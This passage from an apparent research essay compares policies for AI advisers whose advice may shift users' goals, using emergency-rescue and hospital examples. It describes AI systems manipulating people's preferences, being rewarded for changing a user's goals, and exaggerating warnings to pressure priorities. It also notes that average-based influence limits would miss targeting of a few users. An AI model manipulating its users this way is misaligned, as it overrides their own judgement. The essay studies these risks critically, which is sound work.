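$$\Delta(t)=d\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\bigr), \qquad \sum_t \Delta(t)\le B, \qquad \Delta(t)\le\delta_{\max}$$

Here *d* measures distance, *B* caps the total influence, and δ caps the difference at any one moment. Suppose a medic would give her own safety a weight of 0.5 without the adviser, and its warnings raise this to 0.6. Over ten decisions, the difference of 0.1 adds up to 1.0. The adviser has changed the weight only once, but the difference counts again at every decision, so the total could reach *B* on a long mission without any further influence.

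The formula also compares averages, so it would show no influence from an adviser that was equally likely to make her bolder or more cautious by the same amount. If a company applied it across all its users, a system that moved 2% of them by 0.5 would shift the average by only 0.01. A limit for each person would better guard against the kind of targeting that Williams and Carroll observed.

Kanwal and Tran don't settle how large the budget should be or which baseline to use. The baseline may be the harder problem, because nobody can observe what one medic would have wanted without the adviser. A hospital could compare staff who use the adviser with similar staff who don't, but this would show only average effects.

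Merely presenting information can also influence people. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people favour a treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the probabilities are the same. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) examines the deliberate use of such influence to make people's stated preferences fit the model an algorithm uses to learn from them. An adviser's questions can also prompt new requirements, as they did for some simulated shoppers in Drift-Bench++. That isn't necessarily harmful, since people often discover what they want by working on a task, but the adviser shouldn't treat their answers as independent evidence of what they wanted before the questions.

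*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* focuses more on the risk that an assistant will hold people to their old values. It proposes updating the assistant's model of the user rapidly, which may partly prevent this. But with the least steady participants in the kidney study, an assistant that updates rapidly could also copy every temporary fluctuation. How fast it should update depends on why the person is changing, which the assistant usually doesn't know.

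### Four policies and their cost in minutes

In an emergency, the simplest policy is to follow the person's current goal. This takes none of her time and respects her authority over the task. In minute 6 of the rescue mission, the adviser would have started looking for ordinary victims as soon as it recognised the rescuer's new working goal. But this policy also follows her lapses, and it may reward the adviser for causing changes in her goal. The risk of such a reward is greatest for a system trained to maximise satisfaction over many steps. An adviser that only estimates the current goal and recommends the best way to reach it has less to gain from changing that goal, although it may still do so by accident.

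Holding to a goal fixed in advance makes sense if people expect their own judgement to fail. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. A medic might tell her adviser before a shift to keep warning her about unstable walls, however impatient she becomes when someone is calling for help. Deciding this beforehand also takes no time during the emergency. But the adviser can't tell in advance which later objections will be sound. If the medic overrides the warning because an engineer has just declared the wall safe, repeating it wastes her attention. Asking her from time to time whether she still endorses the old goal may not fix this either, because she may still endorse it only because of the adviser's influence.

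A third possibility is to let people explore new goals freely but change the adviser's goal only through an agreed procedure. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) propose this in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* and call it "branch and compare goals". The system starts from the currently authorised goal and creates a separate branch for each alternative. It simulates the consequences of each branch, and people compare the branches, record their reasons and can reject all the alternatives. The system adopts a new goal only after whoever has the authority approves it. Until then, a change in a person's recorded preferences doesn't change what the system does.

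For the planner evacuating the hospital, one branch might move patients as fast as possible and another might keep families together. Seeing that the second takes 20 minutes longer could help her make a better decision than a quick chat reply would. Comparing branches would also leave a record of whether the change was her idea or the adviser's. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure takes time and delays changes, and that the choice of branches can steer people. They examined the approach in hypothetical cases and haven't tested whether it improves decisions.

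In the rescue mission, a two-minute comparison would take a fifth of the available time and, at 0.57 points a second, lose the rescuer about 69 points, more than saving two critical victims would earn. Zhu and colleagues allow immediate adaptation if a choice has little impact, is easy to reverse and has well-understood consequences. Directing a rescuer to a nearby room usually meets those conditions, but taking a patient off a ventilator doesn't. For decisions like that, a hospital could save time by agreeing beforehand who may change the goal and how, so that the surgeon in charge can change it with one sentence during the emergency.

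The fourth policy limits the adviser's influence to protect people whose priorities it might otherwise reshape. However, a strict limit can be dangerous in a rescue. If beliefs count as part of the person's cognitive state, telling a medic that casualty A is still alive is influence, and it may completely change what she does next. A rule that her goals must develop as they would have without the adviser could stop it from telling her the most useful thing it knows. A cap on sudden shifts could also stop it from warning her that a ceiling is about to fall.

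Kanwal and Tran's framework allows a better baseline than silence. They suggest that in education the baseline might be a human tutor. For a medic, it could be an experienced colleague, who would tell her that A was alive. The adviser could then correct her beliefs freely, while the limit would apply to pressure on her priorities, such as repeated warnings that exaggerate the danger. Using this baseline takes no time during the rescue, but someone has to decide beforehand what a good colleague would say.
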